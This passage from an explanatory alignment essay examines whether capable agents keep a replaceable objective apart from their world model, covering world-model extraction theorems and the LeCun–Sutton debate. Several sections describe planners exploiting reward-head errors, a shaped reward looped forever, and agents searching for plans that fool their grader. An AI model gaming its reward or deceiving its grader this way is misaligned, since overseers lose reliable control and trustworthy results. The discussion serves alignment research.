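In the corridor, the basic states might be "in the red room", "in the blue room" and "elsewhere", and ι would assign each latent state to one of them. An agent could then care about which room it is in before it has learned exactly how the rooms work. Tamassia and colleagues' neurosymbolic model has a similar structure, and its named properties were reliable only when training included at least some of their true values. An engineer can supply true values for a room's location, but people would have to supply those for welfare by making judgments, and such judgments caused the trouble in Wentworth's example.

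### Why search finds a reward head's errors

A reward head can be accurate on average and still be unsafe to optimize. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is useless but scores higher than any good plan. A planner that picks the highest-scoring of 10 random plans will choose a useless one about 1% of the time. With 1,000 plans, the chance is 63%, and with 10,000 it is nearly 100%. The head is equally accurate in each case, but a longer search makes the planner more likely to choose a plan that the head has overrated.

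*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) warns that optimizing a learned reward can lead an agent to ignore side effects or seek power. According to *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), an approximate value function is almost never good enough to optimize because it has to be quite close to the true one.

The errors can be ordinary. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they think will help them get it. Suppose someone teaching the corridor agent task B adds a reward of 0.2 for entering cell 2, because it is on the way to the red room. From cell 3, walking to the red room returns 0.2 + 0.81, or 1.01. Stepping in and out of cell 2 forever returns 0.2/(1 − 0.81), or about 1.05, so the best plan under this reward never reaches the red room.

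Turner has argued against building agents that aim to find plans a grader scores highly. Such an agent is in effect looking for inputs that fool the grader. Turner compares a child who cares about working hard with one who cares only about their mother judging that they work hard. Only the second child has a reason to deceive her.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objects that directly instilled values can also be wrong. Someone who tries to make an agent value diamonds may accidentally reward it for pictures of diamonds, and it will then pursue pictures just as hard. Turner replies that an agent with slightly wrong values at least isn't searching for cases that fool its own judgment. They disagree partly about how much harm small errors in values do, and neither has direct evidence from very capable agents.

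In an agent with a replaceable reward head, the search that makes the planner easy to redirect also gives it many opportunities to exploit the head's errors. Keeping the planner close to familiar behavior reduces this risk, but it brings back a behavioral prior that the engineer can't replace as easily as the head.

### Could an engineer retarget an agent directly?

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), Wentworth proposes something like a reward swap inside a network with no labeled reward head. An engineer would find the network's internal concept for the desired goal and the process it uses to search for plans, then connect the two. This would remove the gap between what training rewarded and what the agent pursues.

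The proposal assumes that the network has a suitable concept and a general search process that can work toward any goal. Wentworth acknowledges that either assumption could fail, that someone still has to choose the right goal, and that the method isn't robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Shah doubts that capable networks will contain such a search. Networks can examine only a tiny fraction of possible plans, so most of their skill lies in choosing which ones to examine, and that skill may be specific to the old goal. Another commenter gives the example of the chess program Stockfish, whose methods for judging who is winning would be useless if its goal became having as many pawns as possible.

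Wentworth replies that some shortcuts depend on the environment, not the goal. In a maze, a search can ignore the walls and use straight-line distance as a guide, whatever the destination. Shah accepts that a network could work this way but still expects real networks to be more specialized. MuZero's results support Shah, because its search did badly without the policy it had learned for the old reward. But planners such as PlaNet and RoboJEPA show that engineers can build a search that accepts new goals, even if training doesn't produce one by itself.

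Byrnes notes that the proposal also suits model-based agents whose programmers wrote the search algorithm themselves. The programmers could then directly raise or lower the value of particular concepts in the world model. They would still have to choose the concepts, keep the agent safe until it had learned them, and decide what should happen in cases that a concept doesn't clearly cover.

By the end of 2025, Byrnes was considering both this plan to edit an agent's desires and designing a better reward function, but thought each had severe problems that might not be solvable (*My AGI safety research*). A major concern about editing desires was that the agent would keep learning afterwards, which could change the meaning of the concept the engineer had chosen.

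## Does pressure for capability favour a separate objective?

Pressure for capability favors agents that have learned how their environment works, but it favors a separate objective only under certain conditions. Theorems from 2025 and 2026 show that an agent that does well enough at a wide range of long tasks must contain a fairly accurate model of its environment, but none shows that the agent keeps its objective in a part an engineer could replace.

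Capability pressure means the tendency of developers and training processes to keep whatever design performs best for its cost. The argument that it favors factored agents, whose world model and objective are separate by design, has four premises:

1. Useful agents face many tasks.
2. Those tasks share the same dynamics.
3. Agents can share knowledge of the dynamics more cheaply if their designers keep the reward apart from it.
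4. Developers and training processes keep what is cheaper and better.

A household robot fits all four quite well. It has to do hundreds of chores with one body, and its practice attempts are slow and sometimes break things. A Go program fits badly because its objective never changes.

### Where the premises fail

An agent with one fixed objective needs little knowledge of its environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) measures how much an optimal policy for a single reward reveals about the dynamics. If all possible transition probabilities are equally likely beforehand, the policy conveys exactly n log m bits in an environment with n states and m actions, for any reward that is higher in some states than in others.

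In an environment the size of the corridor, with six states and two actions, specifying one left-or-right choice per state takes 6 bits. The full transition table would take 12 × log₂ 6, or about 31 bits, even if every move had only one possible result.

With a fixed objective, a system can also do better without predicting the world at all. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents that write machine-learning programs. Running one program can take hours, so some agents ask a language model to predict how each candidate would perform. Lee and colleagues instead trained a model, ForeCritic, to choose the better of two programs directly, using 5,000 pairs that had already been run. It chose correctly for 79.4% of 12,438 other pairs, compared with 53% to 62% for general-purpose language models.

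They also proved that predicting an outcome and then deciding can't beat the best direct decision from the same inputs, because the prediction adds no evidence, and that it can do much worse. In their example, each program's log has one entry for success and ten irrelevant entries. The better program succeeds 80% of the time and the worse one 30%, but the irrelevant entries are positive 10% of the time for the better program and 90% for the worse. A simple model that has to fit all 11 entries with one rate estimates 0.16 for the better program and 0.85 for the worse, so it picks the worse program every time.

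The experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of skipping prediction, because ForeCritic was trained on real runs and the general-purpose models were not. Before that training, ForeCritic was right only 54.5% of the time. It also judges programs on only one criterion. Using it to find the program that uses the least memory would require new labels, while an accurate prediction of the whole run could be used for both criteria.

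The second premise fails when tasks involve different bodies or physics, because the agent then has to learn new dynamics as well as a new reward.

The third premise depends on which resources are scarce. Exploring once saves interaction, which matters little to a developer with a fast simulator. Planning can also be too slow, since a robot losing its balance can't wait several seconds for a search to finish. This problem applies only to planning at decision time, because a world model can also be used to train an actor in imagination, and that actor can respond immediately. Factored agents also compete with successor features and model-free agents such as MR.Q, which can carry knowledge from one task to another.

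Developers and training processes select for different things, but the fourth premise does not distinguish between them. Training adjusts weights to reduce the current loss, and the usual losses have no term for how easily the agent can be redirected later. Developers can plan for future tasks, but most benchmarks score agents on the tasks they trained for. Dreamer 4 did slightly better when reward training could change its transformer, so a developer who looked only at that score would remove the boundary between the two. According to *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, model-free methods are far more popular than model-based ones because they are simple and scale well.

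### How to extract a world model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that a sufficiently general agent must have learned its environment's dynamics, whatever its architecture. Their theorem applies to environments with a finite number of states and fixed transition probabilities, where the agent observes the state fully and can get from any state to any other. The agent takes a goal as an input and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.

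A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth is the length of its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate δ up to depth n if its chance of achieving each goal of depth n or less is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Richens and colleagues extract the model by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose the corridor's rooms lead back into the corridor, and moving left from cell 3 works 80% of the time and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. An observer who doesn't know this figure can offer the agent two ways to succeed:

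- Move left first. Then attempt the move from cell 3 ten times, with at most k successes.
- Move right first. Then attempt the move from cell 3 ten times, with more than k successes.

The first move commits the agent to one option, so it shows which one its policy favors. With k = 7, the chance of at most seven successes is 32%, so a good agent moves right. With k = 8, the chance of at most eight is 62%, so it moves left. The observer can infer from the switch at 8 out of 10 that the probability is about 0.8. By repeating this for every transition, the observer can recover the whole table without looking inside the agent.

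The extracted probability P̂ differs from the true probability P by at most

$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If P is 0.8 and the failure rate is 10%, the error is at most 0.06 for goals of depth 101 and 0.019 for goals of depth 1,001. Deeper goals and a lower failure rate both require a more accurate model. The error can still be large relative to the probability of a rare transition, so an imperfect agent may have a poor model of rare transitions.

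The theorem does not cover short-sighted agents. At a depth of 1, the bound is useless because its denominator is zero. Richens and colleagues proved that this is a real exception for agents that pursue only immediate results. For example, if the goal is to be in cell 2 on the next step and moving right never leads there, moving left is the best choice whether it works 1% or 99% of the time, so an observer can't infer the probability from the choice.

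The proof requires competence at only a small set of goals. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, but the average error in the extracted model still shrank in proportion to 1/√n.

### How strong are the theorem's assumptions?

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) questioned whether real agents can have a uniform failure rate. They proved that if an imperfect agent chooses its actions from only the current state and goal, no failure rate below 100% holds for goals of every depth, because small disadvantages multiply. For example, an agent that is 1% less likely than the best agent to complete a subgoal is less than 1% as likely to complete it 500 times in a row.

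They instead test one transition at a time, with goals whose difficulty depends only on that transition. With the same numbers as above and a depth of 101, their bound is 0.026 instead of 0.06. A capable agent may therefore have an accurate model of some parts of its environment and a poor one of others. However, their main algorithm takes the true transition probability as an input, so it can check an agent's knowledge of a known environment but can't recover the transition probabilities of an unknown one.

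*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see everything. Cifuentes also points out that the test goals are odd. They have no time limit, so after the first choice an agent can pursue them optimally by moving at random. It only has to judge correctly which option is more likely. The result might not hold if the agent were penalised for taking too long.

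The goals in this extension also refer to the true state of the environment, which the agent may never observe. If they referred only to observations, an agent that saw the same thing in every state could be optimal without knowing the underlying dynamics.

### When the agent only has to do well on average

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaced the limit on failure at every goal with a limit on average regret. Regret is the share of the best possible success rate that the agent loses. The proof turns predictions into bets on whether something will happen. If the agent places the wrong bet with probability w, its regret is

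$$\delta = w \cdot \frac{4m}{1 + 2m}$$

where m is the distance between the event's probability and 50%. For an event with a probability of 0.8, m is 0.3. An agent that bets against it 10% of the time has a regret of 0.1 × 1.2/1.6, or 0.075. When the odds are clear, an agent can't often bet wrongly and still have low regret. When they are even, either bet is equally good and the agent's choice reveals nothing.

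For tests in which the agent attempts a transition n times, the average error in the extracted model is at most

$$\frac{\bar{\delta}}{c} + \frac{t}{\sqrt{n}} + \text{a term that shrinks like } 1/n$$

Here δ̄ is the average regret, and c and t are constants that depend on a cutoff for how clear the odds must be. With a cutoff of 0.25, c is about 0.67 and t is about 1.73. If the average regret is 5%, the first term is 0.075 however many attempts each test has. In Richens and colleagues' bound, by contrast, the error goes to zero as the goals get deeper. Real agents are more likely to meet Nayebi's weaker assumption, but it gives a weaker guarantee. Tests with a single attempt again don't require an accurate model.

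Nayebi also proved that agents with a limited view need memory. Suppose a sign at the start of each episode shows which end of the corridor leads to the red room, and the agent can't see it afterwards. The view from cell 3 is the same whichever end the sign showed, but the right bet on where "left" leads depends on the sign. An agent that has forgotten the sign must therefore often bet wrongly in at least one of the two cases.

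A simple bet shows only whether the agent's policy treats an event as more or less likely than 50%. To recover the probability itself, Nayebi has the agent choose between betting on the event and entering lotteries with different chances of winning.

One of Nayebi's corollaries is that tasks in separate groups lead to "informational modularity", which means that the agent's memory must keep the distinctions that each group of tasks requires. The corollary does not cover where the agent keeps its objective, so it does not support a separate one.

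### Why the theorems don't imply a replaceable objective

Both theorems assume that the agent receives its goal as an input, so their proofs can't be evidence that training would separate the goal from the agent.

A lookup table that lists the best move in the corridor for every cell and every test goal satisfies Richens and colleagues' assumptions without being a factored agent. An observer could extract the transition probabilities from it, but the table has no reward head or planner, and it lists no moves for other goals. An engineer could use the extracted probabilities to build a factored agent.

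Richens and colleagues say the theorem shows that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. They relate their method to planning, which derives a policy from a model and a goal, and to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from a policy and a model. Their method derives the model from the policy and the goal.

Each method needs two of three things, what an agent does, what it believes and what it wants, to infer the third. An agent that walks right from cell 3 might want the blue room and know where it is, or it might want the red room and wrongly believe that it is to the right. An observer can't tell what the agent believes from what it wants by its behaviour on one task alone, even if an engineer built it with separate parts for each.

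Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents, and they see this as a reason to build explicit world models. Their theorem can also support not building one explicitly, because if every sufficiently general agent ends up with a world model, a developer can get one by training an agent end to end, without designing a separate component for it.

### LeCun's case for separate modules

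Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a prominent case for building the parts separately. LeCun (2022) describes the proposal as a position paper expressing a vision, and it reports no finished system. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) summarizes its six modules:

- Perception estimates the current state of the world.
- The world model fills in what perception misses and predicts what could happen next.
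- The cost module measures the agent's "discomfort", which the agent tries to keep low over time.
- The actor searches for actions with a low predicted cost.
- Short-term memory stores states and their costs.
- The configurator adjusts perception, the world model, the cost module and the actor for each task.

The cost module has two parts, an intrinsic cost and a trainable critic. The designers fix the intrinsic cost, which covers things like damage to the agent, and training doesn't change it. The critic predicts future intrinsic cost, so it would need retraining after a change of objective, as Dreamer's critic does.

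LeCun's main reason for this design is that knowledge should carry over between tasks. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours because they already know a lot about how objects move. In a passage VentureBeat quotes, LeCun suggests that people and animals have a single world model "engine" that they configure for the task at hand, so they can apply what they learned in one situation to another.

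This is an argument for the second and third premises, but LeCun's modules are less independent than they appear in a diagram. The configurator may change the world model's parameters for each task, and the model simulates only the part of the world relevant to that task. Error signals from the cost module can also pass through the other modules and train them. Such a world model is not strictly task-agnostic by the architecture test. Meta AI's summary also leaves open how to build the configurator and train the critic.

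Later robot planners such as V-JEPA 2-AC and RoboJEPA follow LeCun's proposal in using a separate predictor and searching for low-cost actions. But they use a goal image instead of the hard-wired cost and critic he proposed, so their success is evidence for only part of the proposal.

### Sutton's case against building in structure

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that AI researchers have repeatedly built their own understanding into their systems, and that general methods using more computation have then outperformed those systems. In chess and Go, search and learning beat programs designed around human knowledge of the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton concludes that researchers should stop building in "how we think we think".

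The essay doesn't mention reward heads or end-to-end training, so applying it to factored agents means also arguing that a boundary between knowledge and objective is itself a human idea about how minds work. With enough data and computing power, a single network might find a better arrangement, and a fixed boundary could then limit it. Systems have moved in this direction. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that world-action models, some of which predict future observations and actions together, have blurred the distinction between predicting the world and acting in it.

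LeCun's side can reasonably reply that Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that scale, and that an agent that learns a world model and searches through its predictions uses both. Sutton's own Dyna also learned a model and practised in it. The essay most clearly opposes writing the model's content by hand. That objection would count much more against Tamassia and colleagues' named properties than against Dreamer, whose designers include a component for the dynamics but let it learn their content. Harwood and colleagues add that the essay does not settle whether successful systems rely on implicit world models.

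LeCun and Sutton therefore disagree less than it may seem about whether agents need to learn how the world works. It is still unclear whether a human-designed boundary between the world model and the objective will keep its advantage as computing power grows. That depends partly on how often the objective changes. Sutton's examples don't test this because each has a single fixed objective, such as winning at chess or recognizing speech.

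### Three ways an objective could end up separate

If capability pressure favors some kind of separation, the separation could take at least three forms. Each would lead to a different result when an engineer tries to change the objective.

| Form of separation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Module boundary | The agent can pursue a new objective while its predictor stays frozen | The agent succeeds only after the new reward has also trained the predictor |
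| Training stages | A copy saved before reward training learns a new objective more cheaply than the finished agent | The finished agent learns it just as cheaply |
| Learned representations only | Changing some internal activity redirects the agent without changing its predictions | Every change that redirects the agent also alters its predictions |

A separation between predictor and objective is easiest to test when it is a module boundary, because the engineer knows where the boundary is and can freeze the predictor to see whether the agent still adapts to new goals. A labeled reward head isn't enough to pass this test. DreamerV3 has one, but it failed to adapt to moved goals with its world model frozen.

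To test for separation by stage, an engineer could give the same new task to an untrained network, a copy of the agent saved before reward training, and the finished agent. If the earlier copy learns much faster than the untrained network, it contains reusable knowledge. If it also learns faster than the finished agent, reward training has left something that interferes with learning new objectives.

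A separation that exists only in a network's learned representations is harder to find, because nobody designed it. Richens and colleagues describe how interpretability researchers look for implicit world models by finding internal activity that seems to represent the state of the world, changing that activity, and checking whether the agent acts as if the world had changed. A similar test could look for an objective. Suppose one network has learned many corridor tasks. An engineer could take the activity that distinguishes "go to red" from "go to blue" from a "go to red" run and copy it into a run where the agent is heading for blue. If the agent turns around but its predictions of where each move leads stay the same, the network has separated its objective from its world model internally.

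A stronger version of the test would use an objective absent from training, such as staying in the corridor. A network that had only memorized a route for each task would probably fail it. An agent that failed the tests for all three forms could still be very capable, like the lookup table.

On these premises, separate modules for the world model and the objective should work best where objectives change often and interaction data is hard to collect, as in robotics. Separating them by training stage suits developers who have huge amounts of data without rewards and change the objective only occasionally. Training one network on many tasks at once favours sharing knowledge across tasks, but not necessarily keeping that knowledge separate from the network's goals.

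To test the selection argument directly, researchers could train two agents with the same data and computing power, letting reward errors change the world model in only one of them. They would then give both agents a long series of new tasks and measure the total resources each used to learn them. If the argument is right, the agent with the protected world model may start slightly behind but will overtake the other as the tasks accumulate.
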